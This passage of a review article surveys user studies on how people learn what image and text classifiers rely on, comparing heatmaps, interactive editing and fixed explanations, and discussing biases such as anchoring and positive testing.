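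The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows how much of the gap between the comparison group's accuracy and 100% the heatmaps closed. This measure looks a little more favourable, since the share rose after the first session, but it didn't rise again. By either measure, most of the benefit came from the first five pictures. This makes sense if the main thing to learn was that the classifier uses the background, which someone can notice from a handful of heatmaps.

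The other methods and tasks produced different curves. The table shows percent accuracy in sessions 1, 2 and 3. Saliency marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and SmoothGrad averages several such maps to reduce noise.

| Shown with the training pictures | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 |
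| Control heatmap | 53.3, 61.0, 61.4 | 72.0, 78.0, 80.2 | 60.7, 59.2, 48.5 |
| Saliency | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4 | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7, 75.3, 78.0 | 83.0, 85.7, 86.3 | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 |

People who saw Saliency maps started slightly behind the comparison group on the husky and wolf task and finished 10 points ahead. They may have been slow learners in the sense described above. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency maps look noisy when a classifier uses something as large as the background, so people may have needed more examples to make sense of them. Saliency's overall gain on this task wasn't statistically significant, but a single session couldn't have shown even this possible sign of slow learning.

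On the leaves, the comparison group narrowed its gap to the Saliency group from 13 points to 4. Here the heatmaps seem to have made learning faster without leading to much better knowledge in the end, although confirming this would take more sessions.

Utility values from different tasks shouldn't be compared too closely, because the highest possible value depends on the comparison group's score. It is 1.80 when that group scores 55.7%, but only 1.27 when it scores 78.6%.

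### Why nobody learned about the foxes

None of the six methods improved predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons:

- **The heatmaps might not reflect the classifier.** They scored the heatmaps with a deletion test. The scores didn't explain why heatmaps failed for the foxes, and across the other tasks some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful to people.
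- **The heatmaps might be too complicated.** They estimated complexity by how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps weren't noticeably more complex than the others.
- **The marked regions might look too similar in both classes.** They cut out the regions that the heatmaps marked as most important and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare them between classes. Similarity was highest for the foxes overall, and methods with higher similarity were generally less useful.

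They favour the last explanation. As with the Two4Two animals, a heatmap shows where the classifier's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. This matters less for huskies and wolves, because the user can easily see that one marked region is snow and the other is grass.

This convincingly describes what heatmaps leave out, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. High similarity also doesn't always make heatmaps useless. For the leaves, the regions marked by a method called Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above the highest value for the foxes (0.410), yet this method significantly improved people's predictions.

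Another possibility is that the fox classifier's mistakes don't follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures. The comparison group's accuracy also ended where it started, at 58.8%.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is. The thesis also presents an interactive display of the most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

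Participants in Colin and colleagues' study couldn't choose or change the pictures, so their curves show how quickly people learn from examples someone else has picked. People who could explore might learn faster, for example by masking the animal in the first photo, or they might spend all 15 rounds covering trees. The study also didn't test whether the knowledge lasted, and it measured participants' predictions of the classifier's answers, not their beliefs about features.

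### When people explore less

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recorded how much people explored over time. Their classifiers estimate which named concepts are present in a picture, such as "plaque" in a photo of a skin condition, then use these estimates to choose an answer. Users could move a slider for each concept and see whether the answer changed. Twelve doctors diagnosed skin conditions this way. In a second study, 52 of the 104 participants had sliders while playing blackjack with pictures of cards.

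Many participants never moved a slider. Seven of the doctors and 23 of the blackjack players did so at least once, and their use mostly declined over the rounds, except that the blackjack players kept adjusting concepts that the classifier had got wrong. Furby and colleagues conclude that people explored at first, formed a mental model, and then used the sliders only when they needed to.

That may be right, but people also stop exploring when they are bored or don't think it helps. Only 43 of the 336 slider movements (13%) changed the classifier's answer, so some users may have given up because little seemed to happen. The study measured how often people agreed with the classifier and how accurate they were. It didn't test what they believed about the concepts, so the decline in exploration doesn't show that their understanding improved.

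### First impressions

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent results does not affect the final belief, because each result multiplies the odds by its own factor and the product is the same in any order. If people who see the same results in different orders end up with different beliefs, at least some of them have not followed the rule.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found such a difference with a program that recognises activities in cooking videos. They asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search the videos for any combination of action, object and location. Half of the students started with rules involving things the program recognised well, and half with rules involving things it often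 got wrong.

Users who saw the program's weaknesses first later underestimated how accurately it detected the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first estimated this better, but they also made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the program too much. This is a case of anchoring, in which early information influences later judgements too much.

These beliefs were about accuracy, not features. When the students had to predict whether the program would match particular video frames to a search, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, though explanations made them more confident. The order made no significant difference to how often they were right. First impressions might still affect more detailed beliefs, because with scores so close to guessing, the students had probably formed few such beliefs for the order to affect.

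*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, found much weaker effects. The researchers showed 713 people blurred photos in which an image classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and people confirmed the box or moved it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide when the errors appeared. In the first experiment, one group saw boxes that were 40% correct in the first half and 80% correct in the second, another group saw the reverse, and a third saw 60% throughout.

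Early errors by the classifier made people slightly less willing to accept its wrong boxes on difficult photos. Their final boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. All three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. In a second experiment, people saw either a better or a worse classifier in the first session, heard that it had been updated, and then all saw the same one in the second session. They agreed with it to about the same extent whichever classifier they had seen first. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update, but every participant heard about one, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without the announcement.

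The task may explain much of the difference between the two studies. People who can find the face themselves don't need an opinion of the classifier to judge its box, whereas Nourani and colleagues' students had to decide how much to trust each search. Exploring a classifier seems closer to the search task. During exploration, early results also influence what the user tests next, so a different first edit could lead even someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly to different evidence and therefore different beliefs.

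### When reported beliefs don't move

People's reported beliefs often change less than Bayes' rule requires. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was 30%, 60% and 90% on the three tasks. After each of the ten rounds per task, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

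On average, users' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Estimates also carried over between tasks, so someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a second analysis of the same data, shows that the average of one half is largely a mixture of no movement and nearly full movement, rather than a cautious adjustment after every result. The reported belief didn't change in 67.3% of rounds. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The 95% figure probably somewhat overstates how well people update, since it leaves out every round in which someone should have changed their estimate and didn't.

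People may report the same number even after their belief has changed, because they round to convenient numbers or don't bother to move a slider for a small difference. The correct change is often small. The benchmark in these studies treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier results. If someone starts at 80% and this belief is worth ten results, one error should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. If they are still at 80% after ten more results, another error should lower it to only 16/21, or 76%, and many people would probably not move the slider for that.

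But small changes can't explain everything, because some people never changed their estimate in all 30 rounds, even though the results contradicted their estimates about as much as everyone else's. Both groups' estimates were off by about 30 points on average at the start of a task. By the end, the error was still 30 points for the people who never changed their estimate, but had fallen to 21 for the others.

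These studies also measured beliefs about accuracy, so they don't show how readily people revise a belief such as "the classifier ignores the background". One good edit can be much stronger evidence about such a belief than one more right or wrong answer is about accuracy. In the masking example, the belief in snow should rise by 33 points after the first result, which is too large a change for rounding to hide. If a user reports the same belief after an edit like that, a researcher should ask them to predict the result of the same edit on a new photo. A user who now expects "wolf" has learned something that the slider didn't record, while one who still expects the answer to change has probably not revised the belief.

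## Exploring compared with looking at a fixed explanation

People who understand a classifier better after exploring it might have learned just as much from a heatmap, or from seeing more pictures with the classifier's answers. Researchers can test this by comparing explorers with people who learn in other ways. Several studies have made such comparisons, with mixed results, but most measured something other than participants' beliefs about the classifier.

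### Four groups to compare

A complete comparison needs four groups, all of which see the same number of answers from the classifier in the same amount of time:

- Explorers edit pictures and see the new answers.
- Yoked viewers choose nothing. Each of them watches the edits of one particular explorer, in the same order and with the same answers.
- Pair viewers see ordinary, unedited pictures, each with the classifier's answer.
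- Explanation viewers see the same pictures and answers as the pair viewers, plus a static explanation such as a heatmap.

Suppose that accuracy in forward simulation rises by 20 percentage points among the explorers, 14 among the yoked viewers, 12 among the explanation viewers and 5 among the pair viewers. These made-up numbers allow four comparisons:

| Groups compared | Lead (points) | What the lead shows |
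|---|---|---|
| Explorers and yoked viewers | 6 | The value of choosing the edits oneself |
| Yoked viewers and pair viewers | 9 | The value of seeing edited pictures instead of ordinary ones |
| Explanation viewers and pair viewers | 7 | The value of the explanation |
| Explorers and explanation viewers | 8 | Which way of learning works better overall |

The last row is enough for choosing between an editing tool and a heatmap, but it can't show why the explorers learned more. In this example, they lead the pair viewers by 15 points, and 9 of those points come from just seeing edited pictures, so a slideshow of another person's edits would have provided most of the benefit.

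Psychologists have used yoked groups to study how people learn categories. The task resembles exploring a classifier, because the learner picks an example, finds out its category, and tries to work out the rule. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) found that people learned categories faster when they picked the examples themselves than when they saw similar examples they hadn't picked. Markant and Gureckis suggest that people who choose are more engaged and so keep more possible rules in mind.

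Choosing examples doesn't always help. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared people who selected examples with people who received them, and with yoked participants who saw the same sequence as a selector. The results depended on who did the choosing and on the structure of the problem. *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, by MacDonald and Frank, later replicated the study's finding of an advantage for active learning.

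One explanation for the advantage is that learners test one idea at a time and choose examples for that purpose, and these examples may be much less useful to someone with a different idea. An explorer who suspects that the husky classifier uses snow might mask the animal and learn a lot when the answer stays "wolf". A yoked viewer wondering about ears and fur might dismiss the same result as a glitch.

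In their review *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) describe two more benefits of control. It lets people concentrate on information they don't yet have, and it can reveal things they couldn't observe passively. The second benefit clearly applies to image classifiers, since a collection of ordinary photos might not include a husky on pale sand. But Gureckis and Markant also warn that the causes and limits of these benefits remain poorly understood. In *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, Markant (2019) describes the evidence from real-world domains as mixed.

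Six studies of AI systems are relevant to this comparison, but none had a yoked group, in which participants see the edits that someone else chose. Their results therefore can't separate the value of choosing edits from the value of seeing them.

### Telling a bird classifier where to look

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison that uses real photos. To identify a bird, its classifier, CHM-Corr, finds the 50 training photos most similar to the new photo, divides the new photo into 49 squares, and measures how well these match the corresponding squares in each of the 50. The fixed explanation shows five training photos of the predicted species, with the best-matching squares marked.

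CHM-Corr++ adds a grid where users select which squares the classifier compares. The classifier then runs again and gives a new answer and explanation. In one example, the classifier labels a cardinal as a summer tanager when it uses only squares showing the bird's body. When the user adds the beak, the answer changes to "cardinal".

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions, each to accept or reject the classifier's original answer for a photo. That answer was right for half of the 600 photos, so guessing would give a score of 50%. With CHM-Corr++, participants re-ran the classifier an average of 1.93 times per photo.

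| Correct decisions | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All photos | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Classifier originally right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Classifier originally wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference is less than one point. If the two versions were equally helpful, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 75% of the time. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The reported test statistic implies that the true difference could be from about 5 points in favour of the static version to about 6 points in favour of the interactive one. This range may be too narrow, because the test seems to treat the 70 batches of 20 decisions as independent, although only 18 people produced them.

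Nguyen and colleagues also grouped the interactive results by what happened when people redirected the classifier. The last column of the table below shows how often people accepted the original answer, calculated from the study's figures.

| Original answer | After redirecting | Correct decisions | Original answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% | 75.21% |
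| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% | 47.45% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right one | 62.11% | 37.89% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% | 34.57% |

People accepted an answer more often when it stayed the same, whether or not it was right. They seem to have treated stability as a sign of correctness. This would have helped them when a right answer stayed the same or a wrong answer changed, and misled them otherwise. That may be why the overall score barely changed. The breakdown can't prove this, because photos on which the answer changes easily may also be harder for people to judge.

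A stable answer from this classifier wasn't always correct. If the true species was missing from the 50 similar photos, no selection of squares could produce the right answer. In one example, the classifier first labelled a chipping sparrow as a Baird's sparrow. When a user redirected it, the answer changed to three other sparrows in turn, all wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the birds were mostly well centred and clearly visible, so users rarely needed to help the classifier find them.

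The study measured whether people accepted the classifier's answers, not what they believed about the classifier. A user might learn that the classifier needs the beak to recognise a cardinal and still not know whether the bird in the photo is one. An experienced birdwatcher could get every decision right without thinking about the classifier. CHM-Corr++ would suit a study of beliefs quite well because leaving out a square does not paint over the photo, but people would have to predict the classifier's answer before each new run.

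### Explanations without a classifier

Panigrahi and colleagues asked about understanding only through a rating. Their 24 participants had varying experience with birds and machine learning. Each tried 12 explanations for about two minutes apiece. The 12 combined three kinds of explanation with four presentations: a static one, the two controls that only adjusted the display, and the menus for editing the bird.

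Ratings of how well people understood the model didn't differ significantly between the four presentations. In the interviews, 20 participants found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning, but 12 found it overwhelming, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of different edits. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, people tried one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next, so they could have missed features that replace each other or only work together.

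The researchers used mock-ups of these explanations rather than a working classifier, which let them control exactly what people saw. This is reasonable for studying how people use a display, but it can't test convergence, because there is no decision logic for people's beliefs to approach. A simulated AI can provide that logic if it follows a fixed rule, as in Baer and colleagues' study of line charts. Here, the prepared responses didn't have to follow the same rule from one bird to the next.

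The tasks had a similar limitation. People named the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation, so a correct answer showed only that they could read the display. Editing did help people read it. Six participants used editing to understand a static bar chart that had confused them, for example by changing a part's colour to find out why some labels were crossed out.

### Where exploring helped

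The clearest evidence for exploration comes from a study that used tabular data about students. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested 199 people online with a graduate admissions algorithm. The algorithm added up 15 weighted attributes, such as test scores and grades, and used the total to choose one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

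Two groups could change a student's attributes and see the new decision, while two others could only browse fixed profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. For some, they predicted its decision on a new profile, and for others, they chose the change that would most improve a student's chances. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, such as "Unnamed Attribute 1". Participants couldn't answer these from general knowledge, as most people could if asked whether better grades help.

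The averages below come from adding up the coefficients in the paper's regressions:

| What people could use | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.63 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.18 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 5.97 | 7.5 |
| Their own changes | 6.94 | 10.0 |
| Their own changes and bar chart | 7.50 | 11.9 |

The people with fixed profiles and no chart are pair viewers in the sense described above. Explorers without a chart beat them by 1.76 questions. Among people with the chart, explorers beat those with fixed profiles by 1.53 questions. Explorers without a chart also beat people with the chart and fixed profiles by about one question, though the margin of error is almost as large.

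Cheng and colleagues report a larger advantage for the interactive versions, 2.06 questions. Their coefficients are consistent only if this comparison counts people who saw just the list of attributes as static viewers, which somewhat overstates the benefit of exploration. The benefit is still substantial, and self-rated understanding also rose modestly, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

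Explorers spent over four minutes longer than people with the matching static version, so some of their lead may come from the extra time. The paper also describes people using the interfaces to answer the quiz. If explorers still had the tool during the quiz, they could have entered a profile from a question and read off the decision. Correct answers would then show that the tool works, but not that they had learned anything.

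### A larger study with no gain in accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two tasks, people read a table of facts about a defendant and predicted whether that person would violate the terms of release or reoffend. In the third, they read a short biography and chose one of five professions. Some participants saw static highlights of the features the AI used. Others could also move sliders to change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the AI's prediction changed.

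Some groups had this help only during practice. Once it was removed, people who had explored with the interactive tool were not significantly more accurate on any of the tasks than people who had practised with static highlights. People who kept the interactive tool throughout also did not do significantly better than those who kept the highlights. Participants in the interactive groups typically took 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the other groups.

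However, people were predicting what really happened, not what the AI would answer. The AI was right about only 55% to 68% of the defendants, so someone who understood it perfectly and copied all its predictions would have scored no higher. People with no help scored between 54% and 61%. Even much more accurate beliefs about the AI could hardly have changed these scores. There was more room for improvement on the biographies, where the AI was right 77% to 84% of the time, but people could also pick a profession without considering the AI.

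Liu and colleagues also asked which three features had most influenced people's own predictions about defendants. In one task, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions. In the other, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases.

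That concern is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that exploration made beliefs about the AI less accurate. The question was about people's own reasoning, and the researchers compared the answers with real outcomes, not with the AI. Judged by real outcomes, race was one of the three most important features in the second task, so some of the shift was towards the right answer.

Some people in the interactive groups may not have explored much. In a pilot study with 15 people, some barely used the controls, while others used them so much that the session ran long. One person used them only on the first few examples, to find out where the AI's decision changed, and felt no need for them afterwards. Furby and colleagues supposed that their slider users were doing the same.

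### When everyone can edit

Arora and colleagues provide better evidence about what people know after exploring, because they hid the explanations during the test and scored how well people understood the classifier's behaviour. But their study can't show whether exploring is better than looking at a fixed explanation, because all 173 participants could edit the hotel reviews. The groups differed in the kind of help they had while exploring, and some saw no explanations.

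People made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's response to roughly 225 texts over the session. But no group averaged more than 60.5% in forward simulation, where guessing gives 50%. These averages include predictions for the earliest reviews, so they may understate what people knew by the end. Still, they are not evidence that more than 200 edits gave most people a good grasp of the classifier.

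A fixed list of words helped explorers much more than highlights did. Arora and colleagues trained a simpler model to imitate one classifier, which was based on the language model BERT, and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each class. One group saw this list during practice, along with highlighted words in each review. In the test, with both hidden, this group changed the classifier's answer on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had explored without explanations. Highlights from LIME, which explained one review at a time, did not improve results.

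Part of the gain came from remembering the list, since about one in five edits used a word from it. People who saw the list were also no better at forward simulation (55.7% against 57.1%). But the result suggests that static explanations and exploration can work well together. A list of features that matter across many cases gives people something to test as they explore, which is especially useful with thousands of words to choose from.

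### Physicians editing heart traces

Heart traces offer a comparison in which experts had an editor on top of another kind of explanation. Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, asked 11 physicians and three medical students to classify heartbeats with the help of a neural network. They used three displays:

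- The first highlighted the parts of the trace that LIME rated as important and gave the probability of the predicted class.
- The second showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data and their labels.
- The third added an editor to the second, so that people could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the trace.

With each display, people saw 12 heartbeats, four of which the network got wrong. They agreed with 73% of its wrong answers when they had highlights, 48% when they had similar heartbeats, and 50% when they also had the editor. The similar heartbeats seem to have made people more cautious. The editor made no further difference, since two percentage points amount to about one decision when 14 people each see four wrong answers. Everyone used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

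Agreement with wrong answers doesn't measure beliefs about features, but the participants also thought aloud, and ten used the editor to test specific ideas. One physician thought the network had labelled a beat ventricular because it was narrow, and expected stretching it to shift the answer towards "normal". It did, and the physician became more confident in the network. This was effectively counterfactual simulation, although the researchers didn't score such predictions.

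The physician's reason may still have been wrong. Another participant said that ventricular beats should be broad, not narrow. The network's general tendency to move towards "normal" could also have produced the same result. About 89% of its training examples were normal, and edits that people expected to push a trace towards an abnormal class often pushed it towards "normal" instead. The physician could have compressed the beat as well to tell the two explanations apart. If the answer had moved towards "normal" again, narrowness was probably not the cause.

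### Why the results differ

Four of the six studies compare people who could explore with people who couldn't and score both on a task:

| Study | Data | What the score measured | Effect of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Student profiles | Knowledge of the algorithm | 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers out of 12 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Bird photos | Telling right answers from wrong ones | No significant difference |
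| Liu and colleagues | Defendants and biographies | Predicting the truth | No significant difference |
| Suresh and colleagues | Heart traces | Agreement with the network | No clear difference |

The most convincing explanation for the mixed results is that the studies measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues found the only clear benefit, in the only study that scored people on what they knew about the algorithm. The other studies' scores also depend on whether people know the right answer themselves, and exploring a classifier may do little to change that. Exploration could therefore make people's beliefs about an AI more accurate without improving their decisions.

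But the type of data could also explain the pattern. The admissions algorithm had 15 separate attributes, each change affected only one of them, and the algorithm added up their effects before choosing a decision. That makes it nearly ideal for trying one change at a time. Edits to photographs have side effects, and image classifiers often combine features in ways that single edits don't reveal. The closest equivalent with pictures would be a Two4Two classifier with sliders for leg position, colour and the other attributes.

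Expertise in machine learning seems less likely to explain the difference. About 70% of Cheng and colleagues' participants had little or no knowledge of algorithms, and the benefit of exploring didn't depend measurably on their education or technical literacy. Nguyen and colleagues' participants were machine-learning experts and showed no clear benefit. Knowledge of the subject may matter more. The medical students in particular often didn't use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test.

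Extra time can't fully explain the benefit in the admissions study either, since participants who explored in Liu and colleagues' study also spent about five minutes longer and were no more accurate. However, their scores could hardly reflect a better understanding of the AI, so time may still explain part of the benefit. Giving everyone the same amount of time would show whether it does.

Some benefits may also have gone unnoticed because the studies were small. If scores vary as much as they did for the bird photos, a study would need about 80 people in each group, making 20 decisions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Nguyen and colleagues had 18 people in total.

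None of the six studies measured people's beliefs about a trained image classifier both before and after they explored it. None used a vision-language model either, so the studies don't show what people learn when they can change the wording of a question as well as the picture.

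## How users come to believe in the wrong features

Explorers see how the classifier really responds to each picture they try, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion. Some mistakes come from how they interpret a result, and others from which pictures they try. Much of the evidence comes from people who looked at fixed displays or at pictures they hadn't chosen, so it only suggests what explorers may do. The exceptions are a study of loan applications, in which people could edit a case and see the prediction change, and a number puzzle in which they chose what to test.

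### A study with known answers

The participant study by Sixt and colleagues shows several of these mistakes clearly, because the researchers had measured how strongly their Two4Two classifier reacted to each attribute. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees, who had to watch three tutorial videos and pass quizzes about them. They then excluded 48 whose written answers looked copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Carelessness therefore probably explains few of the mistakes the other 192 made.

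Of these, 71 saw the grid of pictures sorted by certainty, 62 saw the gradually changing animals, known as counterfactuals, and 59 saw the highlighted "concepts". The table gives the percentage of people who correctly judged whether each attribute was relevant. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
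| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The averages for the grid and the counterfactuals don't differ significantly, but they combine two opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people notice that colour mattered, but misled some of them about the background. Sixt and colleagues hadn't planned the comparisons for single attributes, though both differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

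### Taking every change as evidence

Both effects probably have the same cause. In the grid, every animal differs from its neighbours in many ways, so a trend in colour is hard to see. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal changes step by step, and anything that changes with it stands out. The background also changed, though by less than a tenth as much as the leg position.

Of the 62 people who saw counterfactuals, 21 mentioned the slight changes in background color, and 12 of those decided that the background was relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about the background. One participant correctly wrote that "the background color changes in every case". But these participants treated a tiny change as the same kind of evidence as a large one, and the display had no scale to show how large a change had to be to count as evidence.

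Exploring a classifier by editing images can mislead users because the editor may change more than they asked for, and because the confidence score may move a little after almost any edit. Even the Two4Two attribute with the weakest effect, one of the rotations, typically shifted the logit by about 0.4, which is enough to raise a confidence score from 0.50 to 0.60. A user who had a slider for each attribute and counted any movement of the score as evidence would conclude that the classifier uses all of them.

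An observer can recognise this mistake when a user lists many features as "relevant" and gives reasons that mention a change but not its size. Asking the user to rank the features by effect should help to confirm it, because someone who has noted only that things changed will struggle to say which change was larger.

### Expecting a rule without exceptions

Four in ten people who saw the sorted grid missed the role of colour. In a preliminary study of 43 people with the same grid, only 49% judged colour correctly. Many participants expected every picture to fit a rule, and most of them failed to find the colour bias. One of them had noticed blue animals of both kinds and wrote, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color".

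This reasoning is unsound because the classifier added colour to stronger evidence from the legs. Changing the colour typically shifted the logit by about 0.9. If a clear Stretchy has a logit of 3, an unfavourable colour lowers it to 2.1, and the answer is still "Stretchy". If the legs are ambiguous and the logit is 0.3, the same change lowers it to −0.6, and the answer becomes "Peeky". A blue Stretchy with its legs far apart therefore shows only that the legs can outweigh the colour.

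Participants who thought in probabilities coped better. One wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue", accepted that there were exceptions, and concluded that colour might help the classifier somewhat.

Fourteen people were confused because an animal with an obvious leg position appeared in the column of pictures that the classifier was uncertain about. Something other than the legs must have caused the uncertainty, so these exceptions could have helped people find another feature.

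With the grid, people were much better at judging shape (93.0%) than colour (59.2%), although the classifier relied more on colour. Shape went with the class in most of the pictures, while colour did so mainly among the few ambiguous animals. People seem to have noticed how often a feature went with the answer rather than how much it affected the answer. Explorers can avoid this confusion by changing the colour themselves. But if they try this on a clear Stretchy and look only at the label, they'll reach the same wrong conclusion, and it will seem better supported because it came from an experiment.

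Participants had a similar expectation of the concept displays. Thirty-eight assumed that if a feature was relevant, the display would highlight all of it, every time. One expected to see only the legs and the nearby part of the spine marked if leg position mattered, but the highlights always covered at least the whole animal. Others couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or rotation was important. The displays were also poor evidence, since the concepts were only weakly correlated with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect). The score of 32% is therefore partly due to the displays, not just to how people read them.

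This mistake typically shows when a user drops a feature after one counterexample, often using words like "always" or "every". To check for it, a researcher can ask what the user would expect for a borderline picture. Someone who has rejected colour altogether will say that colour makes no difference there either.

### Tests that can only confirm

People can also go wrong before they see any result, by choosing tests that their belief is bound to pass. The classic demonstration is a number puzzle in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fit.

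Most people first think of something like "numbers that increase by 2". They propose 6, 8, 10, hear "yes", try a few similar sets, and become confident. The actual rule was "increasing numbers". Every set that increases by 2 also fits this rule, so testing more of them could never show people that they were wrong. They had to try a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7. Only 6 of the 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced at least two, and one reached no conclusion. Wason concluded that the nine were "unable, or unwilling to test their hypotheses".

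*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes the positive test strategy, people's habit of testing cases where they expect the result in question. A negative test tries a case where they don't expect it. The paper argues that which kind of test is better depends on how the person's belief overlaps with the truth.

The husky classifier discussed earlier labels a photo "wolf" whenever the ground at the bottom is pale. The table shows which tests could surprise users who hold various wrong beliefs about what triggers that label.

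| User's belief | Can a photo that fits the belief surprise them? | Can a photo that doesn't fit it surprise them? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow on the ground | No | Yes, a husky on pale sand |
| A pale area anywhere | Yes, a wolf on dark grass under a pale sky | No |
| Snow anywhere in the photo | Yes, a wolf in a green meadow below snowy peaks | Yes, a husky on pale sand |

The user in the first row is in the same position as Wason's participants. This user can put snow under one husky after another, and the classifier will label each one "wolf". Testing photos that fit their belief works well for the user in the second row, who would never discover the mistake from photos without any pale area.

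Klayman and Ha also show why positive tests are often sensible. Suppose a classifier with many classes labels 100 of 1,000 photos "wolf". A user's belief also picks out 100 photos, and 80 of them are the same ones. If the user tests a photo that fits the belief, the chance of a surprise is 20 in 100, or 20%. If they test one that doesn't, it's 20 in 900, or about 2%. In general, if the belief and the classifier each pick out a share *p* of all photos, then

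chance of surprise with a positive test = chance with a negative test × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Positive tests are therefore better whenever the class is in the minority, which is true of almost every class in a classifier with 1,000 classes. With two equally common classes, *p* is 0.5 and the advantage disappears. The formula also assumes that the belief covers about as many photos as the true rule. "Snow on the ground" covers fewer photos than "pale ground", so the advantage does not apply to a user with that belief.

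The other half of the strategy is to start from cases that have the result and check whether they fit the belief. An explorer could look through photos the classifier has labelled "wolf" and check each one for snow. Finding a husky on pale sand among them would expose the first user's mistake, without their having to search photos they expect the classifier to label "husky".

Image editing adds noise, because paint or a poor fill can change the classifier's answer by itself. By Klayman and Ha's analysis, when results are unreliable, the better test is the one whose chance of a surprise is furthest above its unavoidable error rate. Suppose a painted photo that fits the user's belief surprises them 20% of the time, but paint damage alone would do so 18% of the time. An unedited photo that doesn't fit the belief surprises them only 5% of the time, but with almost no error. The unedited photo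 is the better test, because its surprise rate is about 5 points above its error rate, compared with 2 points for the painted one.

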